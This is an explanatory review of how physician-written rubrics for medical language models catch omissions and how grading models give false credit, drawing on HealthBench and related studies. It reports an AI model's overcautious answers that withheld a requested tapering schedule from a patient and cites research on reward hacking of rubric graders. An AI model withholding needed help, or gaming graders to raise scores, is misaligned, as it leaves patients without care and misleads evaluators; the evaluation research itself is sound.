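# Completeness criteria in physician-written rubrics: how well they catch omissions by medical language models, and how they can be gamed

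## How a rubric turns something missing into lost points

A rubric for testing medical language models is a list of criteria, each with a point value, used to grade one answer to one case. Physicians usually write the criteria, and a second language model usually checks whether the answer meets each one. Many are completeness criteria, which award points for including something the case requires, such as a blood test, a follow-up visit, a warning sign to watch for, or an instruction to go to hospital tonight. Physicians write them because a medical answer can be accurate and still leave out something the patient needs.

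Developers publish rubric scores as evidence of how well a model handles medicine, and some also train on the scores. *CLR-voyance* (2026), for instance, describes a hospital model whose training reward came from rubrics generated for each case. So it matters how many omissions the criteria catch, and whether a model can raise its score without giving better advice.

### Omission and commission

An omission is a needed element missing from the answer, such as a test, a follow-up or an escalation to more urgent care. A commission is something wrong or harmful in the answer.

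*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) defines omissions and commissions using physicians' ratings. The researchers took 100 cases from messages in which primary-care doctors at Stanford had asked specialists for advice, listed 4,249 actions a doctor might plausibly take, and had three physicians rate each action from 1 to 9 for how far its benefit outweighs its harm. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher is an omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower is a commission. Ratings of 4 to 6 count as neither, and an error is more severe the further the rating is from the middle of the scale. In their simplified example of a plain urinary tract infection, leaving out the urine test or the antibiotic is an omission, while prescribing opioids or sending the patient to the emergency room is a commission.

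The share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across 20 language models and four medical search tools, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. The counting method probably accounts for some of that share. Wu and colleagues concede that their grader was strict and often scored an action as omitted when the answer implied it but didn't state it. They also concede that many of the missing items were counselling and follow-up, which a specialist writing to a colleague might take for granted.

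Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, tested 30 models on the records of 405 patients with nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer of the upper throat. For the criteria about decisions, use of evidence and the patient's current state, their grader recorded whether each failed item was an omission or an error. Omissions outnumbered errors in 29 of the 30 models, but the balance depended on the task. Models omitted 33.4% of the required decisions and got 0.3% wrong when deciding which examinations a new patient needs, but omitted 3.1% and got 48.2% wrong when assigning the cancer's stage. Models seem more likely to leave things out when drawing up a list than when applying a rule, where they mostly make errors instead.

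### Why exams and fact-checks pass over omissions

Developers used to show their models' medical competence with questions from doctors' examinations. *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, an article in Fierce Healthcare, reports that Ethan Goh, who directs a Stanford group that evaluates medical AI, called those tests saturated, with models scoring close to 100%. Another problem is that a multiple-choice question lists the possible actions, so the model only has to pick one. A doctor in a clinic has to think of an ultrasound before she can decide whether to order it, and omissions happen at this earlier step.

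Zhang and colleagues kept the patient records and the criteria fixed and changed only the request, from a broad open question to a focused task to a checklist naming the elements they expected. All 30 models made worse decisions on average with the broad question than with the focused task, by a median of 10.5 points out of 100. In one case, a model answering the broad question left out the biopsy, the scan for distant spread and the routine blood tests, all of which it had recommended under the focused request. The checklist raised the average in 28 models, though only by a median of about 2 points. So at least some omissions happen because the model fails to work out what the task requires, even though it may well have the knowledge. An exam question would not show this failure, because it already specifies what is required.

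Fact-checking an answer doesn't catch omissions, because the checker only marks the claims the model made as true or false. This measures precision, the share of the model's recommendations that were right. Omissions lower recall, the share of the needed recommendations that the model made, and nobody can compute recall without a list of what was needed. Wu and colleagues found that recall was worse than precision for nearly all the models they tested. They also scored an imaginary adviser who recommends nothing. Such an adviser would pass any fact-check because it makes no false claims, but doing nothing carried a potential for severe harm in 37% of the cases.

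Real answers can show a milder form of the same pattern. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) scores harm from omission and harm from commission on separate scales. In one scenario, a patient has taken a high dose of alprazolam, a tranquilliser, for three years. Her psychiatrist has retired, she has ten days of pills left and a six-week wait for a new doctor, and she asks how to reduce the dose safely. All five graded answers from Claude Opus warned that stopping suddenly is dangerous, listed the emergency signs and suggested places to get a bridging prescription. None gave a tapering schedule, although all five answers to the same question from a psychiatrist did. Over the whole benchmark, Opus averaged 0.16 on the commission scale, which runs from 0 to 3, and 0.79 on the omission scale, which runs from 0 to 4. On the commission scale alone, it would have appeared to do little harm. The figures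 do not describe ordinary use, because Gringras picked scenarios in which caution and usefulness conflict, and Opus graded its own answers here.

An overall impression of quality is not a reliable substitute for the list either. *CardioBench* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2026) scored answers to heart cases both on general clinical quality and on the share of key points, written beforehand by cardiologists, that they covered. On the emergency treatment cases, the quality score was 52 points higher than the key-point score on a 100-point scale. Strict matching against the key points may explain part of this gap, but a reader who saw only the quality score would have little idea how much of the cardiologists' list was missing.

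A rubric lists what a good answer must contain. Physicians write this list before they or the grader look at the answer being tested, so the answer can lose points for each listed item it omits.

### The structure of HealthBench

The best-known set of such rubrics is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations, each ending with a message from a patient or clinician that the tested model must answer. A group of 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries wrote 48,562 different criteria for the replies. The physicians cover 26 specialties and 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compares HealthBench with the paper's own Chinese benchmark, reports that most of HealthBench's conversations were generated by language models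 rather than taken from real consultations, and that its median case has 11 criteria. OpenAI uses its own model, GPT-4.1, to grade the replies.

Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. Positive points reward something the physicians wanted in the reply, and negative points punish something they did not want. Each criterion also carries a tag for one of five axes, the kinds of skill it tests. The port of the benchmark in Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, part of a public library of evaluation code, gives their shares:

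| Axis | What it covers | Share of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Whether the reply includes all the essential information, steps and risks | 39% |
| Accuracy | Whether the content is correct and signals uncertainty where the evidence is weak | 33% |
| Context awareness | Whether the reply responds to cues in the situation and asks for missing details | 16% |
| Communication quality | Whether the reply is clear and suits the reader | 8% |
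| Instruction following | Whether the reply does what the user asked, within safety | 4% |

The conversations fall into seven themes. The emergency referrals theme, with 482 conversations, tests whether a model recognises an urgent situation and sends the user to the right level of care, so sending someone to hospital unnecessarily also counts as a failure. Responding under uncertainty, also known as hedging, has 1,071 conversations in which symptoms are ambiguous or the evidence is unsettled. The other themes are global health, context-seeking, health data tasks (such as writing a clinical note), communication fitted to the user's expertise, and response depth. Each conversation has a theme and each criterion within it has an axis, so a conversation about an emergency will normally have criteria on several axes.

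Most criteria apply to only one case. The most important exceptions are the 34 consensus criteria, which physicians agreed on and which recur across many cases. The HealthBench Consensus subset contains the 3,671 conversations with at least one positive consensus criterion. Another subset, HealthBench Hard, contains 1,000 conversations that are especially difficult for models.

### From criteria to a score

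The grader reads the conversation, the reply and one criterion, returns "met" or "not met", and moves on to the next criterion. The score of the reply is then a fraction:

**score = points of all criteria met, negative ones included ÷ sum of all positive points in the rubric**

Negative points reduce the numerator but don't change the denominator, so a reply earns the maximum score of 100% by meeting every positive criterion and no negative one. The benchmark score is the average over all cases, which count equally regardless of how many points their rubrics hold.

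In one of the worked examples in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), a clinician writes that a patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis is getting worse and that the oxygen level keeps dropping. The reply proposes a drug regimen, extra oxygen and close monitoring, but does not send the patient to emergency care. The rubric has two criteria worth 5 points each. The reply fails the one that requires an early, clear emergency referral and meets the one that requires it to be relevant and not ask for needless details, so it scores 5/10, or 50%. In a rubric worth 30 points, failing the same 5-point criterion would have lost the reply a sixth of the available points instead of half.

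In a second example, physicians wrote the same requirement twice, once as a reward and once as a penalty. A patient with haemophilia, a disorder of blood clotting, is bleeding into a joint, and their blood pressure is falling despite treatment. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the user to call for help within the first one or two sentences, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for a specific dose of clotting factor, for a maximum of 25. It deducts 10 if the reply fails to direct the user to emergency help. A reply that opens with the advice to call for help and mentions fluids but gives no dose scores 17/25, or 68%. If that advice comes in the last paragraph instead, the reply loses the reward for early mention but avoids the penalty, and scores 7/25, or 28%. If the advice is missing, the reply scores −3/25, or −12%.

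Implementations handle negative scores differently. Ravichandran and colleagues describe a procedure that raises each reply's negative score to zero before averaging. Inspect Evals lets individual replies keep negative scores and limits only the final average to the range from 0 to 1. Under the first rule, once a reply's score has fallen to zero, further omissions or penalties don't lower it.

When a rubric penalizes an omission, the grader has to answer "met" if it doesn't find the information in the response. The grading prompt of *NPCBench* (2026), another benchmark on nasopharyngeal cancer, has a specific rule for criteria with wording such as "fails to mention", which the grader should mark true only if the required information is absent from the response. For ordinary negative criteria, the same prompt requires the grader to point to specific offending content.

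### A swollen calf after a flight

A small example makes the arithmetic easier to follow. The case, rubric and answers below are invented, not taken from HealthBench.

A user writes that she flew home from a long trip two days ago and that her left calf is now swollen and sore, while the right one is normal. She may have a blood clot in a deep vein of the leg, and part of it could break off and travel to the lungs. A physician writes five criteria worth a total of 30 points. Answer A explains that the swelling could be a strained muscle or a clot and that an ultrasound scan can tell the two apart. It tells her to call an ambulance if she becomes short of breath or has chest pain, and asks whether she has had a clot before or takes hormones. It suggests seeing her doctor again in two weeks if the leg has not improved, but does not tell her to have it examined today.

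| Criterion | Points | Answer A |
|---|---|---|
| Advises assessment for a clot today | +10 | not met |
| Names ultrasound as the test | +7 | met |
| Gives the emergency warning signs | +5 | met |
| Asks about risk factors for clots | +5 | met |
| Arranges follow-up | +3 | met |

Answer A earns 7 + 5 + 5 + 3 = 20 of 30 points, or 67%. Nothing in it is false, so a fact-checker would find no errors, but the omission lowers its rubric score by 33 percentage points.

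How much the omission lowers the score depends on how the physician writes the rubric. If she adds a sixth criterion that takes away 8 points when an answer fails to advise same-day assessment, the same Answer A scores (20 − 8)/30 = 12/30, or 40%. If she writes only the penalty and leaves out the 10-point reward, the positive points add up to 20 and the score is 12/20, or 60%. The table compares these versions. In each one, Answer A would score 100% if it included the missing advice.

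| What the rubric contains on same-day assessment | Score of answer A | Cost of the omission |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of 10 and penalty of 8 | 12/30 = 40% | 60 percentage points |
| Penalty of 8 only | 12/20 = 60% | 40 percentage points |
| Reward of 10 only | 20/30 = 67% | 33 percentage points |
| Nothing | 20/20 = 100% | none |

A criterion's weight matters as much as its sign. Zheng and colleagues give each case in their benchmark 30 criteria of equal weight, so in their raw average a missed same-day referral would lower the score by one thirtieth of the total, the same as any other unmet item. They acknowledge that equal weights do not reflect how much errors differ in clinical severity. A 10-point criterion in HealthBench is an attempt to reflect that difference, and its weight rests on the judgment of one physician or a small group.

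The points also don't distinguish omissions from bad advice. If answer A had told the user to rest the leg for a week before seeing anyone, it would have missed the first criterion and lost the same 10 points, unless the physician had written a separate penalty for advising delay. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by having their grader label a failed item as an omission or an error. HealthBench records only "met" and "not met", so one has to read the answer to find out whether an unmet completeness criterion means that something is missing or wrong.

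### Omissions outside the completeness axis

Besides the overall score, Inspect Evals can report a score for each axis, computed with the same fraction over the criteria that carry that tag. The completeness score doesn't capture every omission, because the axis definitions place some omissions under other axes. Asking the user about risk factors belongs under context awareness, which covers the search for missing details, so a model that never asks loses nothing on completeness. Advice to be seen today could go under completeness, where Ravichandran and colleagues place the referral in their tuberculosis example, or under context awareness, because it responds to cues in the situation. Completeness also overlaps with accuracy, where another of their examples lists a criterion that calls for a "factually correct and safe, complete response".

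In the calf case, the score on each axis depends heavily on how the criteria are tagged. If the risk-factor question is tagged as context awareness and the other four criteria as completeness, answer A scores 15/25 (60%) on completeness. If the same-day assessment is also tagged as context awareness, completeness rises to 15/15 (100%) and context awareness falls from 100% to 5/15 (33%). The overall score is 67% either way. Counting omissions in HealthBench therefore requires checking each criterion on every axis and picking out those that an answer can fail by leaving something out, including the negative ones that begin with "fails to". Even that count assumes that the grader judged each of them correctly, and it doesn't reflect the deductions for length that some versions of the score apply.

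## Which omissions the authors of a rubric foresee

A grader checks only the criteria in the rubric, so answer A in the calf example scored 100% once the rubric contained nothing on same-day assessment. How many omissions a rubric can catch therefore depends first on its author, who decides which criteria apply only to this case and which apply to many, how narrowly to word them, and when to stop adding criteria.

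### Thirty criteria for every case

The physician-written rubrics in ClinConsensus, Zheng and colleagues' benchmark of 2,500 Chinese cases, each have exactly 30 criteria. The researchers chose this number after a pilot batch in which rubrics with too few criteria missed the core content of a case, while rubrics with too many spread the grading over minor details. Most cases needed between 28 and 32 criteria, and using the same number for every case also made scores easier to compare.

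HealthBench's median case has 11 criteria. The Chinese cases have nearly three times as many, probably because the two groups of physicians disagreed about which steps are essential and which are merely useful, rather than because the Chinese cases require that much more of an answer. Leaving out a step that only one group considers essential counts as an omission in that group's benchmark but not in the other.

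Because the number of criteria was fixed and a simple case may not have 30 requirements of its own, physicians filled its rubric with a larger share of common criteria, such as clear communication and safe, lawful advice. Complex cases got more criteria of their own. The physicians could consult a bank of 73 common criteria, which cover matters such as follow-up advice and whether the emergency warning signs come at the start of the answer. A few, such as whether a user feedback mechanism exists, concern the whole product, so no grader could judge them from an answer. Of the 75,000 criteria in the finished benchmark, about 42% appear in only one case, and about 60% appear in no more than 20.

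This mix affects how many omissions a rubric catches. Across 11 models, answers met the most widely shared criteria, which cover communication, disclaimers and safety rules, 60.2% of the time. They met the criteria on the clinical content of the case only 38.8% of the time, and every model did worse on these criteria than on the shared ones. The same answer can therefore score quite differently on two rubrics of the same length, depending on how much of each rubric is about the patient.

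One of their examples shows how a physician turns a case into a list of criteria. A 62-year-old man with long-standing high blood pressure has had chest tightness on exertion, and then chest pain at night with sweating, which went away by itself. Under the guidelines, a doctor should suspect a heart attack or something close to it, send him for emergency assessment even though the pain has stopped, and order an ECG and a troponin test, which detects damage to the heart muscle. The doctor should also limit any drug advice and plan follow-up. In the paper's summary, the expectation about the ECG and troponin becomes a criterion for a substantive clinical workup. This broad wording lets the grader accept a sensible test that the physician didn't think of, but a reply that includes an ECG and omits the troponin test might pass too. A criterion that named troponin would catch that omission, but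 it would take up one more of the 30 places.

Zheng and colleagues also sorted the failures of low-scoring answers into types. Some answers gave no emergency trigger, meaning the sign or threshold at which the patient should seek urgent care. Others gave a treatment plan without a sequence or conditions, drug advice without doses or contraindications, or follow-up without dates or reasons to come back sooner. The remaining types are leaving out facts from the patient's chart, leaving reasoning implicit, and giving advice that doesn't fit Chinese guidelines or rules. The score counts all these failures equally, and the researchers leave weighting to future work.

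This list comes from unmet criteria and the grader's explanations, so it can only contain omissions that a physician had already thought of. One case involved a patient on cancer immunotherapy who may have developed pneumonitis, an inflammation of the lungs that the treatment can cause. All 11 models left out the same specialist tests and the same steps for managing the side effect. The benchmark caught these omissions because the physician who wrote the rubric had included those tests and steps. If the physician had also overlooked them, all 11 incomplete answers could have scored well.

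### Deleting a step and grading the answer again

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, measured this kind of gap by introducing errors into answers and checking whether the scores fell. OpenAI's o3 model answered 500 HealthBench questions. Another model, which did not see the rubric, then copied the answers and put one error into each copy. A program checked that the edit stayed within set limits, and a third model checked that the error could affect diagnosis or treatment and that the text still read naturally. The grader then scored the original and the copy separately against HealthBench's rubric.

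The researchers repeated the test on two other benchmarks. LiveMedBench takes its cases from real online medical consultations, and a language model derives its rubrics from reference answers. HealthBench Professional has 525 tasks from physicians' work, such as consultations, clinical notes and literature searches, and physicians wrote its rubrics.

Most of the 13 error types are commissions, such as a wrong dose, a wrong diagnosis or an invented study. Two are omissions. In one, the editing model deletes a critical step, such as an instruction or a safeguard. In the other, it deletes a question or test that the case needs. For both, it could cut up to about six sentences but add almost nothing.

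Twelve reviewers, including five doctors and four medical students, judged whether a sample of the errors could change the patient's diagnosis or management. Two reviewers rated each of 117 pairs, and 80.3% of the ratings were yes. For deleted steps, 17 of 18 ratings were yes. These ratings cover only nine pairs, but they suggest that the deletions were seldom trivial.

The table gives the share of pairs in which the original scored higher than the damaged copy, for some of the error types.

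| Error in the copy | HealthBench | LiveMedBench | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to wait replaces needed care | 72.8% | 35.9% | 10.2% |
| Wrong treatment | 60.5% | 38.0% | 14.2% |
| Critical step deleted | 33.6% | 16.9% | 9.6% |
| Wrong dose | 19.9% | 8.9% | 3.6% |
| Wrong numeric threshold | 15.8% | 11.5% | 5.8% |
| All 13 types | 31.1% | 16.1% | 7.0% |

On HealthBench, deleting a critical step from an answer left the score unchanged in 55.8% of 226 pairs, raised it in 10.6%, and lowered it in the remaining 33.6%. Deleting a needed step should rarely improve an answer, so most of the increases are probably grading noise. If noise lowers scores about as often as it raises them, the rubrics caught closer to 23% of the deletions than 33.6%.

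An unchanged score doesn't prove that the rubric's author forgot the step. The grader may have given credit for the missing step anyway, or the answer may have made the same point elsewhere. Farrow and colleagues tested how much the grader mattered by regrading a similar set of HealthBench pairs with two other models. The share of errors of all types that lowered the score rose from about 31% to about 40%, but a tie was still the most common result. They conclude that the main limit is coverage, meaning whether any criterion addresses the fact that the error changed.

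HealthBench Professional did worst, and its rubrics are short, averaging 2.16 criteria per question against 11.45 in HealthBench. But extra criteria help only if they address the right fact. Farrow and colleagues found that irrelevant criteria didn't improve results, and that criteria specific to the question separated originals from copies better than criteria shared across questions.

### Narrow criteria, broad criteria and the missing step

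In a separate experiment, Farrow and colleagues studied why specific criteria work better. They graded 490 pairs of correct and false answers to medical questions with specific rubrics, in which 79% of the criteria concerned particular facts. When they removed those criteria, the share of tied scores on the hardest pairs rose from 3.6% to 39%. In a second, generic rubric, broad criteria on relevance and completeness contributed little, partly because the false answers contained wrong statements, not just omissions.

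A narrow criterion gives the grader something definite to check, but it covers only what the author anticipated. A broad criterion can cover more, but it relies on the grader's own medical knowledge. Broad criteria are especially weak for catching omissions, because a criterion such as "covers all the important steps" leaves the grader to identify those steps, which the physician's list was supposed to specify.

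In principle, omissions should be easier to foresee than commissions. A model can get a dose or a threshold wrong in more ways than anyone could list, but the list of what a case needs is much shorter, and a physician can work it out before reading any answer. The figures for urgency fit this reasoning. Replacing a referral with advice to wait is both an omission and a commission, and HealthBench's rubrics registered this change in nearly three quarters of pairs. This is probably because physicians nearly always think about urgency when they write a rubric for an urgent case.

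The rubrics, though, caught plain deletions hardly more often than errors overall. This is probably because a good answer contains many steps whose absence a clinician would notice, while a rubric has only about 11 criteria, not all of them about completeness, and names just a few of those steps. The results for other models point the same way. The median answer was 492 tokens long for o3 (a token is a word or part of one) and 266 for another model, Kimi K3. With a different model making the edits, the rubrics caught deleted steps more reliably in Kimi K3's shorter answers. Farrow and colleagues found that the rubrics missed errors in general more often in longer answers, although length explained less than half of the gap between models.

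The bigger difference between commissions and omissions is that fact-checking can still catch a commission after a rubric misses it. Farrow and colleagues took 380 pairs of original and damaged answers with tied scores and had a model check each claim against search results. The model flagged the inserted error in roughly 78% of the damaged copies. It also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the originals, and those flags may or may not have been correct. The researchers left both types of omission out of this test because a deleted step leaves no claim to look up.

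These results may not fully apply to the omissions that models make on their own, because every deleted step was one that o3 had thought to include. In practice, the missing steps are those that didn't occur to the model. Physicians could be better at foreseeing these, because they know where inexperienced doctors make mistakes, or worse, because the steps are obscure, and we can't tell which from these experiments.

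### Criteria written with hindsight

Another way to decide what a case requires is to look at what happened to the patient. *CLR-voyance* splits each hospital admission near the middle and shows the tested model only the records up to that point. A second language model sees the whole admission and writes a question, a reference answer and a rubric in HealthBench's format. The question must be answerable from the earlier records, and at least one later event must support the reference answer.

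This method gives the author a record of real decisions to work from, but it also creates a risk of hindsight. In an invented example, a patient with a fever gets antibiotics and doesn't improve, and on day four the team orders a scan that shows an abscess. An author who knows this might write a criterion that requires the scan on day two, when it was reasonable to wait and see whether the antibiotics worked. An answer without the scan would lose points for an omission that no doctor could have recognised at the time. The two rules limit this risk for the question and the reference answer, but the author sees the whole admission again when writing the rubric in a later step.

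The criteria for accuracy and completeness are based on what the hospital team did next, so if the team overlooked something, the author may never write a criterion for it. The researchers also excluded patients who died or returned to hospital within two years, because they wanted the later record to show successful care. This makes the rubrics less likely to reward harmful decisions, but it also removes many of the cases in which a team's omission had visible consequences. An author could learn the most about what teams forget from those cases.

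Four physicians reviewed the rubrics for 230 cases. Two orthopaedic surgeons judged about 83% of the criteria relevant in cases involving the spine, and two family doctors judged 94% relevant in cases involving obesity. None of the four marked a question as clinically invalid. An answer could still lose points on the remaining criteria, about 17% in the spine cases and 6% in the obesity cases.

The reviewers could also add criteria. The surgeons' additions came to 2.7%, and the family doctors added none. More criteria could still have been missing, because a reviewer can easily cross out an unsuitable item but has to think of a missing one without help. Models fail at the same step when they answer an open question. It would be safer to have physicians write their own lists before they see the generated one.

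### Where physicians disagree

Even with plenty of time and no hindsight, two competent physicians may write different lists. In the study by Farrow and colleagues, the reviewers agreed on eight of the nine pairs in which the copy lacked a critical step, but on only five of the nine in which it lacked a needed question or test. Physicians write a criterion for a question if they think it could change the patient's care, and they may disagree about that. The sample is tiny, but the result makes sense because doctors differ a good deal in how much they want to know before they act.

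In *CLR-voyance*, the surgeons and family doctors disagreed about how thorough an answer should be. The surgeons wanted exhaustive answers, and one called missing something "medical negligence". The family doctors wanted the answer first and tests that took account of limited resources. In blinded comparisons with GPT-5, the surgeons preferred the trained model, which gave long answers, 85.6% of the time, while the family doctors preferred it 48% of the time. The two pairs judged different patients, so specialty may not explain the whole difference. Still, a rubric written by those surgeons would probably require some tests that the family doctors would call wasteful.

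A rubric can also penalise a valid alternative. In the calf example, one criterion gives 7 points for naming ultrasound. A doctor who thinks the risk is low may reasonably start with a D-dimer, a blood test that can help rule out a clot. An answer that recommends a same-day D-dimer and meets every other criterion scores 23/30, or 77%, even though it omits nothing the patient needs. The author could reword the criterion to accept any suitable test, but then the grader has to know which tests are suitable.

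The risk is greater when the criteria come from one patient's history. *CLR-voyance* notes that almost every plausible action in clinical care looks reasonable, and it uses what the patient's care team did as the only available ground truth. The criteria therefore reward the team's plan without showing that other plans were worse. ClinConsensus builds in a different kind of preference, because its bank of common criteria ranks Chinese guidelines first, East Asian ones second, and those from elsewhere last. This is sensible for a test of practice in China, but an answer that follows a sound European guideline could lose points, and the score would look the same as if the answer had missed a step.

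### Whether omissions are the commoner failure

Concern about omissions rests partly on the claim that medical models leave things out more often than they get things wrong. Counts by Wu and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues support this claim, and rubric scores seem to as well. On the test cases in *CLR-voyance*, GPT-5 failed to meet 31.8% of the criteria that award points, but triggered the penalties for unsafe content only 1.79% of the time.

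The problem with such comparisons is that the number of omissions depends on the length of the list. Suppose an answer makes eight correct recommendations and one wrong one. If the list of needed items includes those eight, the answer has two omissions when the list has ten items and 22 when it has 30. It has one error of commission in both cases.

Zheng and colleagues had physicians from leading Chinese hospitals answer 285 of the benchmark's cases, and other physicians graded the answers. On average, the answers met 10.19 of the 30 criteria, or 34%. If good doctors leave out two thirds of what a rubric calls for, many of its items are probably desirable but not necessary, although the physicians may also have been careless, or written briefly because they took much for granted. The models scored between 39.6% and 52.1% on this benchmark, but these scores don't measure their rate of omission,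 partly because the researchers had removed the cases on which three earlier models scored above 50%.

Errors of commission are easy to undercount because a penalty applies only to an error that the rubric's author anticipated. If HealthBench's rubrics register only about a fifth of wrong doses, as the experiments with damaged answers indicate, a low rate of triggered penalties is weak evidence that a model makes few mistakes. Some of the unmet criteria in such a comparison may also reflect wrong answers rather than missing ones.

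Wu and colleagues' study avoids some of these problems because it takes both kinds of error from one list of actions and counts severe harm instead of items. It is therefore better evidence than a comparison of rubric scores, despite its strict grader. The balance in Zhang and colleagues' study depended on the task, so the claim seems sound mainly for open questions about what to do next, where a model has to draw up the plan itself. The ratio of omissions to commissions remains uncertain, and an estimate based on rubric scores will probably be too high.

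## How a grading model decides that something is missing

Even when a physician has foreseen an omission and written a criterion for it, the answer loses points only if the grader detects that the item is missing. A criterion such as "advises assessment for a clot today" makes this easier because the grader only has to check for one named item. Without a criterion, it must first work out what the answer should contain and then identify what is absent. Language models are fairly good at checking for a named item but bad at this open-ended search, so a rubric helps by replacing the search with many small checks.

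### Checking for one named item

Suppose that the physician in the calf example merges two of her criteria into one, "advises ultrasound and assessment today", worth 17 points. A careful grader would apply it to answer A in three steps:

1. Split the criterion into its parts, an ultrasound and an assessment today.
2. Search the answer for each part. Answer A names ultrasound as the way to tell a clot from a strained muscle, but the only appointment it suggests is in two weeks, if the leg has not improved.
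3. Combine the results. The grading prompt used by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, allows a ruling of "met" only if the answer satisfies every part, so this criterion is unmet.

Answer A then scores 13/30, or 43%. If the grader stops once it has found the ultrasound, it rules the criterion met, and answer A scores 30/30, or 100%, even though the answer doesn't tell the patient to be seen today. This is false credit, which means the grader decides that an answer meets a criterion when it doesn't. With two separate criteria, answer A scored 67%, and a grader that found the ultrasound would still have had to check for the same-day assessment.

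The same prompt makes an exception for examples. If a criterion introduces a list with "such as", "for example" or "including", the answer doesn't need everything on the list. An answer that mentions only chest pain would therefore get full points on a criterion that asks for "emergency signs such as breathlessness, chest pain and coughing up blood". A better grader wouldn't help, because the instructions allow this. To catch the omission, the physician would have to require all three signs or give each its own criterion.

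A penalty for an omission can fail in a similar way. If the criterion is "fails to advise assessment today" and the grader infers that advice from an answer that doesn't give it, the grader marks the criterion "not met" and deducts no points.

### How often graders give false credit

Mahmoud and colleagues tested several graders before using any in training. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered 1,000 medical questions, and each grader ruled on the answers using RubricHub's automatically generated rubrics. The researchers compared these rulings with the majority vote of three stronger models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives some of the results as percentages of all rulings.

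| Grader | Same ruling as the panel | False credit | Credit wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0% | 7.7% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% |

Graders miss omissions more often than the false credit column suggests, because its percentages include rulings on criteria that the answers met. In another part of the study, the same untrained model satisfied about 29% of its criteria by weight. If the share was similar here, about 71% of the rulings concerned unmet criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B would have given credit for roughly 7% of those criteria, GPT-4o-mini for 15%, and Qwen3-30B-A3B for about half. Qwen3-30B-A3B rarely denied earned credit, but only because it ruled "met" so often.

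The two kinds of error partly cancel out in an average score. If all criteria had equal weight, GPT-4o-mini would raise the average by only 3.5 points out of 100, even though it got 17% of rulings wrong. A benchmark score can be about right while the rulings on particular omissions are unreliable.

The panel is not a perfect standard either. Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the models with medical experts on about 3,200 rulings from a different set of questions and rubrics. Their measure, macro-F1, averages a grader's performance on "met" and "not met" rulings, so a grader can't do well by always giving the more common one. The panel's members scored between 79.7 and 80.9 out of 100, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3. Since GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel did, some of its 4.8% false credit may come from cases where the panel was wrong.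 Grading each criterion separately, as HealthBench does, instead of the whole rubric at once changed agreement with the experts by less than 1.5 points.

False credit at these rates would not explain why the HealthBench score stayed the same for more than half of the steps that Farrow and colleagues deleted. This supports their view that the main problem is missing criteria. But a deleted step is probably harder to notice than most omissions, because the rest of a good answer covers the same subject and makes the step easy to infer.

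### What graders accept in place of the missing item

Mahmoud and colleagues studied how graders go wrong by collecting 53,447 rulings in which the grader gave credit and all three panel members refused it. The rulings come from four training runs, two on medical questions and two on science questions. GPT-5.4 wrote a sentence explaining the cause of each error, and a smaller model sorted the sentences into classes. The examples in the last column apply the classes to the invented calf case.

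| Class of false credit | Share | How a grader might credit "advises ultrasound and assessment today" |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | It finds the ultrasound and ignores the missing time limit |
| Implied content | 34.6% | It infers from the mention of a clot that the patient should go today |
| Loose match | 29.4% | It accepts the appointment in two weeks as an assessment |

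In nearly all the errors in the first class, the criterion required two things and the answer supplied only one. In the second class, about half the errors involved a claim that the answer never made, and the rest involved a claim that lacked a required reason, contrast or qualifier. In most of the third class, the grader checked only that the answer addressed the right topic.

Implied content is a particular problem for medical advice. A clinician who reads that a swollen leg may contain a clot will conclude that somebody should examine it today, and a language model can make the same inference. The patient may not, so the physician wanted the answer to state it.

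GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three classes occurred in almost the same proportions. A stronger grader seems to make the same kinds of mistakes less often. Physicians could probably prevent many errors in the first class by giving each requirement its own criterion, though this would make the rubric longer. For the other two classes, writing exactly what the answer has to state, such as "tells her to have the leg examined today", should help more than splitting criteria.

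### Agreement with physicians

Physicians also disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion, which limits how well any grader can agree with them. For HealthBench, physicians ruled on whether answers met the 34 consensus criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) uses these rulings to test DeepSeek-V4-Pro as a grader on 29,511 answer-criterion pairs, each with about two physician rulings on average. It scores the model by balanced F1, which again gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" and runs from 0 to 1. A grader that always returned the same ruling could not score above 0.5.

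| | All 34 criteria | Emergency referrals | Hedging | Complex responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Average physician | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.71 | – | – | – |

The GPT-4.1 figure comes from HealthBench's developers, and GPT-4.1 is also the benchmark's usual grader. It agreed with physicians better than the average physician did, but that doesn't show better clinical judgment. A physician who grades unusually strictly or leniently will often differ from colleagues, while a model that grades with about average strictness can agree with each of them more often.

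DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched the average physician on emergency referrals, where an omission can do the most harm, but a score of 0.65 still means frequent disagreement. Some consensus criteria require judgment, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly or buries it in other text. Two physicians can easily disagree about that, but they would seldom disagree about whether an answer mentions ultrasound. Agreement is therefore probably higher on narrow completeness criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues found scores of around 80 out of 100, which is consistent with this, although they used different answers and a slightly different calculation.

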